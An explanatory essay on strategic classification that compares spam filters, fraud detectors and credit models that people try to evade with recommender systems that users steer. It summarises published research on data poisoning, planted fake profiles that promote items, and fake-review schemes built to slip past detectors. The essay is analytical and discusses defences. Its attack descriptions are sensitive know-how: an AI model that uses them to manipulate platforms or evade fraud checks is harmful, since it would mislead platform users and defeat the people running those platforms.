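# Classifiers that people try to evade, compared with recommender systems

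## What people want from a model that judges them

A classifier is a model that assigns an item or a person to a category. For example, it may label an email as spam or not spam, or predict whether a loan applicant will repay or default. Most classifiers come from machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from past examples whose correct category is already known. The deployer is the organisation that chooses and runs the model.

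A music service and a spam filter can use the same learning methods, but the people they judge want different things. A jazz listener benefits when the service predicts her taste correctly, while a spammer benefits when the filter misclassifies his advertisement as a private letter. Both can change what the model measures about them, and once they do, the deployer's past data become less representative of future cases. Whether that hurts the deployer depends on what these people want and what they give up to make the change.

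### From features to a decision

A classifier works on features, which are measured properties of an item, such as whether an email contains a certain word. Naive Bayes, the usual method for spam filters in the early 2000s, turns these features into a score. During training, it counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail. Suppose "free" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. The ratio is 10 to 1, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so an email that contains the word gains 2.3 points. If "seminar" has the opposite ratio, it subtracts 2.3 points. The email's score is the sum over all the words, with a correction for how common spam is overall.

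The deployer turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. A false negative is a harmful item that the classifier misses, and a false positive is a harmless item that it flags. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University on predicting re-arrest also separate estimating each person's risk from setting the cut-off, which follows from how bad each kind of error is.

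*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) values a spam filter's correct decisions at 1, missed spam at −1, and lost legitimate emails at −10, −100 or −1,000. With a penalty of 10 for losing a legitimate email, the filter should flag an email only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. With a penalty of 1,000, that threshold rises to about 500 times. On a collection of 2,893 emails, of which 481 were spam, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 increased the number of missed spam emails from 94 to 165 and reduced the number of lost legitimate ones from 2 to 1. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error at the expense of the other, so a deployer who wants to reduce both needs better features or a better way of combining them.

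Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, counts both kinds of error equally, and it can be high even for a useless model. A filter that let through every email in that collection would be 83% accurate. The problem is worse when the cases sought are much rarer, as in airline screening.

### Held-out accuracy and what it takes for granted

Training usually produces several candidate models, and the deployer has to pick one. The standard method is to set aside some of the past data, train on the rest, and compare the candidates' accuracy on the data set aside, called held-out accuracy. If the deployer compared them on the training data instead, a model that had only memorised that data would look perfect. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data this way the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

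The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a page for students, describes a researcher with 900 items for training and 100 for testing. A rival's method gets 68% on the test items and her own gets 64%. She changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps experimenting, and reports 77% after eight experiments. With only 100 test items, chance can easily move a result by five percentage points, so the best of eight attempts will probably look better than the method really is. The page therefore advises using test data only once, if possible.

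Even a perfectly disciplined test relies on two further assumptions: that future cases will come from the same source as past ones, and that this source does not depend on which model the deployer installs. The second assumption gets much less attention. Dalvi and colleagues noted that essentially all the methods of their day assumed the process generating data was independent of the analyst's own activities.

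*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that change what they predict, uses D for the original source of data and D(θ) for the source after model θ (the Greek letter theta) is deployed. Held-out accuracy measures how well θ does on D, but the deployer's results depend on how well it does on D(θ). The two agree if deployment doesn't change the data. Otherwise, a model can score best on the held-out test and still be a poor choice.

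People can make a model's prediction false even when they want it to be right. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that predicts a small country road will be the fastest way home after a concert. Many drivers take the road, and the resulting jam makes the prediction false. Kehrenberg and colleagues also describe loan applicants who learn which financial features a bank's model uses, such as payment patterns, and deliberately change them. The correlations in the bank's historical records then stop holding.

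### The best response

Research on such deliberate changes is called strategic classification. The goal is to learn a classifier for people who will spend effort or money changing their features to get the result they want. Researchers usually model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the deployer first commits to a classifier and the people being classified respond after seeing it.

Write x for a person's features at the start, x′ for the features after a change, h(x′) for the classifier's output on the changed features, and c(x, x′) for the manipulation cost, which is what the person pays in money, effort or lost purpose to get from x to x′. The person's best response is then to

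choose x′ to maximise h(x′) − c(x, x′).

A person makes a change only if the new prediction is worth the cost of obtaining it. The output h is +1 for a favourable prediction and −1 for an unfavourable one, so moving from unfavourable to favourable gains the person 2, and nobody will make a change that costs more than that.

This version assumes that everyone wants a positive classification. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) argue that this assumption is too narrow and rewrite the formula so that the person's aim is a replaceable term. In the table, 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. The cost is multiplied by one half because success now counts for 1 instead of 2. The true category is y, and the person's belief about it is ỹ.

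| What the person wants | Quantity to maximise | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable prediction | 1{h(x′) = 1} − ½c(x, x′) | An applicant who wants the loan, whether or not she will repay it |
| A wrong prediction | 1{h(x′) ≠ y} − ½c(x, x′) | A fraudster whose payment the bank's detector should stop |
| A correct prediction | 1{h(x′) = ỹ} − ½c(x, x′) | A listener who wants songs she will enjoy |

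The listener's rule contains ỹ because people can be mistaken about themselves. Someone who wrongly thinks she likes free jazz will steer the service towards records she then skips. Levanon and Rosenfeld treat her belief as a noisy estimate of the truth, and the deployer benefits from her effort only if the estimate is accurate enough.

A fraudster who wants a favourable prediction also wants a wrong one, because his payment is fraudulent. For honest people, the favourable prediction is the correct one. If a detector flags a shopkeeper's unusual but lawful payment and she changes how she pays to get through, the prediction about her becomes correct.

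Much depends on the cost function. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that some features, such as date of birth, cannot change, so their cost is infinite, and that others, such as the number of previous loans, can change in only one direction. For the rest, researchers often assume that the cost grows with the square of the change, so small changes are easy and large ones soon become impractical. An evader, meaning someone who changes an item that the classifier should flag so that it escapes, faces a further cost because the altered item still has to do its job. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not rewrite his emails to the point where they no longer help to sell the product.

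### One threshold, two people

Suppose a model scores people or items in points and outputs yes at 50 points or more. Changing a score takes one unit of effort per point, and the result a person wants is worth 10 units of effort to them. A person therefore has a reason to change a score only if it is within 10 points of the side of the threshold they want.

Suppose first that the model is a fraud detector, where yes means the bank stops the payment. A fraudster's payment scores 56. He splits the sum or changes the timing until the score is just below 50. He loses a little over 6 by doing this and gains 10, so he ends up almost 4 ahead. His change makes the model's correct prediction wrong.

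A music service could use the same model, with yes meaning that the service recommends jazz. A jazz lover has a score of 44, perhaps because she shares the account with her children. She rates some albums and follows a few musicians until her score reaches 50. This takes 6 units of effort and gets her recommendations worth 10, so she is 4 better off. Her new score also corrects the model's prediction about her, which was wrong before.

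The fraudster and the jazz lover move almost the same distance, at the same cost and for the same reward. Both stop as soon as the output flips, because moving further would add cost but no reward. Levanon and Rosenfeld likewise find that the users in their model who move land directly on the decision boundary. A held-out test on old data would have counted the fraudster at 56 as a success and the jazz lover at 44 as a failure, but after deployment his move makes the prediction wrong and hers makes it right. The test is therefore too optimistic about the detector and too pessimistic about the music service, even though the model and the threshold are the same.

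A loan applicant with 44 points falls in between. She too rises to 50, but the effect on accuracy depends on whether she would have repaid. If one reliable and one unreliable applicant both rise from 44 to 50, the bank stops wrongly rejecting the first but starts wrongly accepting the second. This assumes, as the classical model does, that raising a score doesn't change whether the applicant would repay. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops that assumption because the actions that change a feature often improve the outcome too. An applicant who pays off a credit card to raise her score may really have become a safer borrower, but a family that buys books because a model treats them as a sign of a promising student may have done little to make the student more promising.

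The example depends on how the cost grows with the size of the change. If it grew with the square of the change, moving six points would cost 36, and neither the fraudster nor the jazz lover would do it. Only people within about three points of the threshold would move.

The outcome depends just as much on what people know, and secrecy can protect a detector but harm a recommender. The fraudster and the jazz lover both knew that the threshold was 50. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic in most settings, because institutions keep their models private and people see only some of the predictions. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) considers people who face a set of possible classifiers and want to be sure of their result under all of them. If the fraudster knows only that the threshold is between 45 and 50, he has to drop below 45 to be safe, which costs more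 than 11, so he gives up. The jazz lover also gives up if she has to allow for a threshold as high as 55, and the service keeps misclassifying her.

The formula is best treated as a hypothesis about behaviour. It assumes that people know their costs and calculate without error, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) tries to replace this with a more realistic account. Data on how people actually respond are also scarce. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has mapped a population's responses by deploying one model after another in the real world and recording the results. Researchers mostly take an ordinary dataset and use a formula to simulate how the people in it would respond. Many experiments in this field therefore test how well a method handles the assumed response, not whether people respond that way.

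### Evasion, poisoning and drift

The fraudster in the example practises evasion, which means he changes an item after the model has been trained so that the model misjudges it. Evasion does not require technical skill. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. People used methods such as wearing masks or holding up pictures and videos of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently.

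Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is being trained. The attacker plants false data in the training set, which changes the model itself. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on spam filters in which the attacker sends spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. Once the filter trains on these messages, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and begins to flag legitimate mail. False positives rise until the filter is no longer worth using. In the worked example, an evader moves his own score from 56 to below 50, whereas a poisoner leaves his item alone and shifts the scoring rule or the threshold. The two attacks therefore need different defences. Guarding the training data does not prevent evasion, and Dalvi and colleagues showed how much damage evasion alone can do when the training set is assumed to be untampered.

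Data also change for reasons unrelated to how people respond to a model. Researchers call this concept drift, and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) distinguishes two main forms. In virtual drift, the mix of inputs changes, though the relation between features and categories may stay the same. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise cars from pictures taken on sunny days and is then given pictures taken in rain and snow. In real drift, the relation itself changes, so the same features now indicate a different category. Detecting this typically requires new labelled examples.

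By these definitions, successful evasion is also drift. Few payments that scored just under 50 were fraudulent before the bank installed its detector, and many are now. The definitions cover how the data changed but not why, so the term is used loosely. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), for example, describes fraudsters slowly adapting their techniques over months as "gradual drift". But the cause matters a great deal when choosing a model. One way to check it is to ask whether the data would have changed in the same way if the deployer had installed a different model, or none. Snow would have fallen anyway, but the fraudster's payment scores just under 50 because the threshold is 50. If the threshold had been 70, he would have left the score at 56.

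Dalvi and colleagues made this point in 2004, writing that methods that track drift let the data change over time but do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". Their experiments suggest that changes aimed at a filter can do much more harm than ordinary drift. On unaltered mail, with the lowest of the three penalties, their ordinary filter missed 94 of 481 spam emails and had a held-out accuracy of about 97%. They then simulated a spammer who knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed all 481, and its accuracy fell to 83%, no better than having no filter. To imitate ordinary drift, they trained filters on this collection, which came from a linguistics mailing list, and ran them on a different one made up of spam and messages about conferences and jobs. These filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second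 collection itself. The comparison is uneven, since the simulated spammer had perfect information and the drift test covered only one pair of collections.

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent data. If the drift came from a change in the weather, the new model will work until the weather changes again. But if people were responding to the old model, they will respond to the new one too, and the deployer may have to retrain repeatedly without ever catching up. Regular retraining also gives attackers a chance to poison the training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite systems that detect attacks on industrial controls. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because its normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a faulty sensor during retraining can train the detector to accept them, and the detector then misses the real attack.

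## Recommender systems, their users and planted profiles

A recommender system predicts which items a person will like and shows her those first. Music services, video platforms and online shops use these systems, and most of their users have good reason to help them predict accurately. When a music service learns that a listener likes piano trios, she hears more of them and the company keeps a subscriber.

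A bad recommendation does little harm to the service or the listener. A listener who gets a song she dislikes skips it and loses a few seconds, whereas a bank that approves the wrong applicant can lose the whole loan. The service can therefore play her something unfamiliar to see how she reacts, but few banks would lend to people they expect to default in order to learn more about them.

The service also gets quick feedback on its recommendations. A listener can skip a song within seconds, while a lender may wait years to see whether a borrower repays and never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The feedback is mostly truthful, since a listener who praises music she hates will get more of it. But some listeners still press "like" on songs they hate, and some accounts belong to sellers who don't care what the service recommends to them.

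### What it means for incentives to be aligned

Levanon and Rosenfeld, who wrote the response rule for people who want a correct prediction, also define when a whole learning task has aligned incentives. Write Δ_h(x) for the features a person ends up with after responding to classifier h. Incentives are aligned if the model class, meaning the set of models from which training picks one, contains some h such that, for every classifier h′ in the class,

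error rate of h on Δ_h(x) ≤ error rate of h′ on x.

The right-hand side is the best the service could do if no listeners changed their profiles. Suppose the best model for unchanged profiles is wrong about 20 listeners out of 100. If another model is wrong about only 12 once the listeners have adjusted their profiles to it, those adjustments have helped the service and the condition holds.

The definition counts only the deployer's errors, so it is looser than the idea behind it. Suppose that a bank's best threshold is 50 points when nobody changes their score, and that every applicant can raise their score by up to ten points. If the bank sets the threshold at 60 instead, applicants with 50 to 59 points raise their scores to 60, and the bank approves the same people as before. Its error rate hasn't changed, so the condition holds, even though these applicants had to work for a loan they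 would have got anyway. Levanon and Rosenfeld's informal description, in which people's changes improve results for both sides, excludes this case.

They also model how a recommender's user might decide what to change. She remembers some items she has already tried and knows whether she liked them. She then chooses the profile x′ that maximises

(share of the remembered items that h predicts correctly) − ½c(x, x′).

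Suppose a user remembers ten records and the service would be right about six of them. She could raise that to nine by following several musicians. Accuracy rises by 0.3, so she makes the change if its cost c is below 0.6. The service knows a great deal about past users in general, but she knows a little about herself that it doesn't. Ten records are a small sample, though, and if she bought them all in the same year, she may fit her profile to a taste she has since lost.

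Levanon and Rosenfeld conclude that a deployer with aligned incentives should explain its model clearly to users, because the changes users make then do the most good. The jazz lover who had to guess the threshold gave up, but with an explanation she would have known that six points were enough. For loans and hiring, however, Levanon and Rosenfeld consider the effects of openness ambiguous.

The argument is sound within its limits, but there is little evidence for it. Their recommender experiment used real fashion data but simulated responses, so it did not test whether customers would understand an explanation or act on it. They also assume that the deployer knows during training what each person believes about her own tastes, which a company would have to collect separately. The advice also assumes that everyone who reads the explanation wants a correct prediction.

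### The music-player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether listeners really change their behaviour to steer a recommender. They started from a simple model. A naive listener responds to each song in whatever way she enjoys most at that moment. A strategic listener tries to maximise her total enjoyment over all the T songs she expects to hear,

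U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T),

where Z is a song, B is what she does when it plays and U is the enjoyment she gets. What she does now can change which songs come later, so she may skip a song she likes or sit through one she doesn't. A naive listener behaves the same whatever she believes about the algorithm and however long she expects to use it. If people's behaviour changes with those beliefs, some of them must be strategic.

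Cen and colleagues built their own music player and recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was extreme, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random from a collection of 196, whatever the listener did, so any difference between groups had to come from the instructions.

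The instructions varied in two ways. Half the participants read at the start that the study was testing a music discovery algorithm, which would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what music people in general like. This difference was the incentive condition, because only the first half had a reason to influence later recommendations.

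Before the second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another read that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. A third group read only that they should behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

| What participants read | Comparison group | Difference in songs liked or disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes count more | No information | 2.9 more |
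| Listening time counts more | No information | 3.0 fewer |
| You will get personal recommendations | A study of general taste | 3.6 more |

The widest gap was between the two informed groups. People who read that likes and dislikes counted more used them on 11.7 songs on average, against 6.4 for people who read that listening time counted more. Cen and colleagues report a ratio of 1.9, though these averages give 1.8. Participants who expected recommendations also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and clicked 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. They spent less time on each song, which fits the idea that they gave up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm faster.

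People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, and telling someone that a button matters may remind her to press it. Cen and colleagues point out that the group told about listening time used likes and dislikes less, although its instructions never mentioned those buttons. These people seem to have inferred that the buttons no longer mattered much. The evidence that they also changed their listening times is weaker. The times varied more from song to song in this group, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

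The incentive condition is harder to explain as obedience, since each participant saw only one description of the study and it said nothing about how the algorithm worked. But people who expect to get something at the end may just pay more attention. If they were pressing "like" because they knew it would count, the promise of recommendations should have had its largest effect on the group told that likes counted. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of this. They suggest that people already believe from experience that likes are the best way to influence a music service, and use them more whenever they care about the result.

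Their comparison of frequent and occasional users supports the idea that people act when they have something to gain. The promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used services such as Spotify more than once a week, compared with 1.5 among the rest. Age made less difference than the researchers had expected. Participants under 35 responded to the promise mainly by skipping faster, while older participants mainly used the like and dislike buttons.

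After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so on their own accounts, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions, and the standard deviation of the 47% figure was 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have reminded people of times they had done it.

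Two participants gave a "like" to a Blink-182 song they did not enjoy during the study, because they wanted more rock or punk. Others leave a playlist running for a day or two to change their recommendations, or look something up in a private window to avoid affecting them. One YouTube user gives a "like" to videos he doesn't enjoy and a "dislike" to ones he does, so that the site keeps offering him new things. He finds what he wants to watch through his subscriptions.

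### Misleading data from people with nothing to hide

The Blink-182 listener wants the service to learn her taste, but it has no button for "more punk, but not this song", so she presses "like". This correctly signals her taste in genres, but the service also records that she likes a song she hates. It may then recommend that song to similar listeners.

Such data also go out of date when the service changes. Suppose 100 people hear a song. Twenty enjoy it and press "like", and ten who dislike it press "like" to get more of the genre, so the service records 30 likes. Later the service announces that listening time now matters more. The ten stop pressing "like", and so do half of the twenty. The song now gets ten likes from the same audience, whose tastes have not changed. A model trained on the old data will still predict 30, and a test on held-out data from before the change will have shown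 that prediction to be accurate.

Counting clicks can be a misleading way to compare two recommenders. In an example from Cen and colleagues, a platform tries a new algorithm and keeps it because people press "like" more often. But people may be pressing it more because the recommendations have got worse and they are trying to correct them.

The likes come from D(θ), a data distribution that depends on the model, as a fraud detector's data do, even though the people producing the likes are on the deployer's side. The remedy is different because a recommender's deployer can ask users what they mean, whereas a fraud detector has to withstand what people do. Cen and colleagues call for better ways of finding out what people prefer, and suggest testing methods that let users take part more directly.

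### How common steering is, and who it is for

In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a Google Research paper on future research problems, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz expect strategic behaviour by users to be "relatively limited" if it exists at all. They think users rarely consider the system as a whole, and that when users do act strategically, they are often trying to help a favourite artist or news outlet.

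Much of Boutilier and colleagues' disagreement with Cen and colleagues is about what "strategic" means. Boutilier and colleagues call behaviour strategic when it anticipates how other agents will react. Their example is a listener who picks a song she doesn't much like so that the service will offer her more by the same artist. If she believes that the service is trying to serve her, they count this as ordinary planning, but Cen and colleagues would call it strategic. They also disagree about how often people do this. Cen and colleagues have measurements, while Boutilier and colleagues offer an expectation without data. However, the measurements come from an artificial setting in which people had just read how the algorithm worked, and real services seldom tell their users that.

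A small survey adds some support to the view that steering is common. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, questioned 100 users of social media, streaming and music platforms. Ninety-two believed that their actions affected their own recommendations. Sixty-eight had deliberately interacted with something to influence those recommendations, and 62 had deliberately avoided interacting with something for the same reason.

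Fedorova and colleagues also found that 57 users believed they affected other people's recommendations, and 32 had acted on that belief. Most of those who had promoted something wanted to support a creator or source they liked, and a few mentioned charity. Those who had held back gave more varied reasons, such as not wanting to spread false news. The sample is too small to reliably estimate how common this is in the population, but it shows that some users try to change what the service predicts about somebody else, a motive that the listener's response rule leaves out.

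Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's taste from the ratings of people with similar tastes. The service lacks most of the ratings it would need, so it finds a few strong patterns in the ones it has and uses them to estimate the rest. A small group with unusual tastes produces a weak pattern, which the service may drop. If it does, it recommends them whatever is popular.

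Fedorova and colleagues analyse what happens when some mainstream users deliberately rate a niche item more highly than they otherwise would. If they raise their ratings enough, the pattern of the minority who like the item becomes strong enough for the service to keep. If they raise them too much, the service classifies them as members of the minority and gives them the wrong recommendations. Between these limits, the minority gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The company can also gain, because people interact more with its content.

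They tried this on data from Goodreads, a site where readers record their books. They simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books each added one of ten niche books to their shelves. Recommendations for readers of niche books improved, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers, so the result shows only that the method can work. It also means that untrue ratings can improve recommendations. One user's recommendations depend on other users' data, and a seller can exploit this to sell an unwanted book.

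### How planted profiles work

Suppose a bookshop predicts Ana's ratings by averaging the ratings of similar readers. It counts readers as similar if their ratings are within one star of Ana's on each of the three books she has rated. Ana has read neither the rival book nor the promoted one, and the shop will recommend whichever has the higher predicted rating.

| Reader | Crime novel 1 | Crime novel 2 | Romance | Rival book | Promoted book |
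|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | ? | ? |
| Ben | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Planted 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |
| Planted 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | – | 5 |

Before the seller of the promoted book plants any profiles, only Ben and Carla count as similar to Ana. The shop predicts a rating of 3 for the rival book and (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5 for the promoted book, so it recommends the rival. The seller then opens two accounts. From each account, he rates the crime novels and the romance as a crime reader would and gives his own book five stars. Both accounts count as similar to Ana, so the prediction for the promoted book rises to (2 + 1 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 3.25, and the shop now recommends it to her.

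The seller wants a wrong prediction about Ana and gets it by poisoning the shop's data. He does not care what the shop recommends to his two accounts. Ana has done nothing to deserve this and cannot notice it. Explaining the model to users would also help the seller, because he would learn which ratings make an account look similar to hers.

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attacks typically needed to control more than 1% of a platform's users to have a noticeable effect, which means more than 10,000 accounts on a platform with a million users. Mao and colleagues looked for an attack that would work with 0.05%, or 500 accounts.

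Their method promotes the book indirectly. A book far from the target readers' tastes is hard to push to them, so the attacker first finds an item that is easier to push, called the trigger item, and fills the planted profiles with both. Recommenders treat items that appear together in many profiles as related, so some of the trigger item's success passes to the book.

To find the trigger, the attacker trains a substitute model on whatever data he can get from the platform. He runs one round of the attack for each candidate item and picks the one on which the attack makes the most progress. He then adjusts the planted profiles, retraining the substitute at each step to see what works. He can do all this without seeing the platform's own model, as long as his data is much like the data that model was trained on.

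Mao and colleagues tested this on four public datasets and three kinds of recommender. They measured the share of targeted users who would see the promoted item among their top 20 recommendations. For Amazon books and one common type of recommender, nobody saw it without an attack or after an older attack of the same size. With their method, ten planted users brought the share to 1.14%, and five brought it to 0.38%. The planted users were nominally 0.1% and 0.05% of all users, calculated from the half of the data that the attacker could see.

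These effects are small. The percentages for this dataset are all multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests that the book reached about twelve readers in one case and four in the other. The method worked less well when the targeted readers had nothing in common. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, a single planted user raised the share from 5.8% to 6.2% for the same type of recommender. But the share without an attack differed by about half a percentage point between two sets of runs, so a gain of this size may be due to chance.

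The study establishes that the 1% figure is not a safe lower limit, but not that 500 accounts would be enough on a platform with a million users. Its datasets had between about 6,000 and 32,000 users, and Mao and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence about large commercial platforms. A real attacker would also have to pay for accounts, make their activity look natural over time and get past the platform's checks for bots and fraud.

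### Getting past the fraud detector

Those checks make the seller an evader too, because his profiles have to mislead the recommender and also get past the fraud detector, a separate classifier that looks for accounts like his. Changes that help with one task tend to hurt the other, because a profile that promotes a book strongly also looks odd.

Mao and colleagues measured this trade-off with a simple detector that looks for unusual pairs of items within a profile. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random planted profile as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When every planted profile contained both the trigger and the promoted book, the detector scored 0.72 and the book reached 0.74% of targeted readers. When only 30% of the planted profiles contained both, the detector's score fell to 0.61, but the book's reach also fell by nearly half,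 to 0.40%.

An older detector, which spreads suspicion from one account to others through the items they share, scored at most 0.22. A score that far below 0.5 means the detector usually ranked planted profiles as less suspicious than real ones, so reversing its ranking would give a score of at least 0.78. But a platform would need some examples of planted profiles to know that it should reverse the ranking.

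Such examples are also the weak point when a company builds fraud detection into the recommender itself. Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*, studied a system called GraphRfi that does this. It estimates the probability that each user is genuine and multiplies that user's part of the training error by it:

weighted error = P(genuine) × (predicted rating − actual rating)².

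Ratings from suspicious accounts therefore have little influence on what the model learns. Ana's bookshop can apply the same idea by weighting the average. If Ben and Carla each have a weight of 1 and the planted accounts each have a weight of 0.1, the prediction for the promoted book is (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2.2, or about 1.8, so the rival book, at 3, ranks above it again.

But GraphRfi learns to recognise fake users from accounts already labelled as fake or normal. Lai and colleagues argue that correct labels are extremely hard to get in practice, and that some fake users will be labelled normal. The system then learns to treat them as normal users. If it gives the two planted accounts in the bookshop a weight of 0.9, the prediction rises to about 3.2 and the promoted book wins after all.

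Their remedy treats the labels as uncertain and revises them during training when an account's behaviour contradicts them. They report that this greatly reduces the damage, even when the company can reliably identify only 30% of the fake users at the start. They tested it against an attacker with full knowledge of the data and the algorithm, a stronger attacker than most companies would face.

Lai and colleagues also assume that the company both trains and tests its model on data that already contain the planted ratings. This is realistic, and it makes held-out accuracy a poor way to detect the attack. If the company sets aside some ratings at random, some of the seller's five-star ratings will be among them, and a model that has learned to predict those ratings will score as more accurate.

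### Review spammers who adapt

Sellers also plant reviews, which influence shoppers directly as well as through rankings. Suppose a product has 100 reviews with an average of 3.0 stars and gets about ten new ones a month. To raise the average to 3.5, its seller needs 34 five-star reviews. If they all arrive in the same month, the burst is easy to see. The seller can spread them over a year, but then has to wait a year for the full benefit. If the seller adds one two-star review for every four five-star ones to make the ratings look more natural, it takes about 56 reviews in total to reach the same average.

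In *Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection*, Ge, Ma and colleagues (2018) worked out this kind of calculation in detail for detectors that ignore the text of reviews and look at ratings over time. Such detectors check, for example, whether the number of reviews jumps, whether the average rating rises faster than its history predicts, and whether too many ratings are positive. Ge and colleagues wrote a program that generates fake ratings to raise a product's average while keeping chosen signals within their normal range.

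Ge and colleagues ran their program on 383 Amazon products and 327 restaurants on the review site Yelp. When the program had to avoid only the signals based on the number of reviews and the average rating, it found a workable plan in more than 70% of the periods they tried. When it also had to keep the mix of ratings normal, it had to post some negative reviews of the product it was promoting, and each fake review had much less effect. They concluded that a spammer cannot profitably evade many signals at once.

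They used these simulated attacks to train a better detector. On Amazon it scored 0.93 against a random mixture of attacks, where 0.5 is guessing, but only 0.74 against the most effective attack, which kept the volume and the average within normal limits. They argued that a platform could safely publish this detector, because a spammer who adapted to it would lose most of the benefit of spamming. If that is right, secrecy matters less when the evidence of fraud is closely tied to what makes it profitable.

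The argument has a gap because Ge and colleagues wrote both the detector and the spammers' program. They did so because data on real evasion were scarce, but the program could only try the kinds of evasion they had thought of. A real seller can look for ways to raise his rating without fake reviews.

One such method is "catalogue abuse", in which a seller takes the reviews of a successful product and attaches them to a different one. The reviews can all be genuine and come from real customers, so a detector that looks for suspicious accounts or sudden bursts of praise may find nothing wrong. In June 2025, Amazon settled a case with the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, by formally undertaking to act against catalogue abuse and improve how it finds and removes fake reviews. Amazon also undertook to punish offenders, including by banning businesses from selling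 and users from posting reviews. Bans make manipulation riskier even if the detector stays the same, because a banned seller loses the whole shop and not just the fake reviews.

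## Phone-based scoring in Kenya and the measured cost of manipulation

A borrower falls between the jazz lover and the seller who plants reviews. She wants the loan whether or not she will repay it, but she may be honest and believe she deserves it.

Digital lenders in Kenya make small loans through a phone app. The app runs in the background and records how the applicant uses her phone, including her calls, movements and social media activity. A model trained on earlier borrowers turns these records into a credit score. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding.

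The score relies on correlation. People who make many calls may repay more often, but a borrower can make more calls without becoming more likely to repay. Borrowers have reason to find out what counts because a better score brings a larger loan. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people listed getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for keeping savings in mobile money accounts. Saving for this reason is hardly fraud, but Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a scam artist had spent months studying one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then taken $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

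Lenders usually defend against manipulation either by keeping the model secret and retraining it from time to time, or by leaving out features that look easy to change. Björkegren and colleagues object that the second method treats every feature as either free or impossible to change, when people can change most of them at some cost. They ran an experiment to measure that cost.

### From theory to measurement

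The theory was already well developed. In *Strategic Classification* (2016), Hardt, Megiddo, Papadimitriou and Wootters showed that finding a nearly optimal classifier when people game it is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. They also gave a fast method for certain kinds of manipulation cost, and Björkegren and colleagues work with costs of this kind.

Brückner and Scheffer showed in 2011 how to include people's best responses in the quantity that training minimises. Later researchers relaxed the assumptions of Hardt and his co-authors one by one, considering people whose manipulation costs differ, people who know only part of the rule, applicants who compete for rank, and deployers who must learn over repeated rounds.

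Almost all of this work took the cost function as given. A theorist can prove results about c(x, x′) without measuring it, but a lender needs to know what it costs a customer to send ten more texts. In 2025 Björkegren and colleagues wrote that they were unaware of any other work that had estimated such a rule, deployed it and evaluated it under real manipulation. Their experiment also recorded how people responded to many different rules, which partly fills the gap in data that Kehrenberg and colleagues identified.

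### An app that paid people to change their habits

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi. They built an app called Smart Sensing and enrolled 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. The app recorded when people called and texted, which other apps they used and how they charged their phones, among other things. The researchers computed more than 1,000 features from this data. Financial regulations prevented them from making real loans, so they paid rewards instead. Average weekly payouts were close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80.

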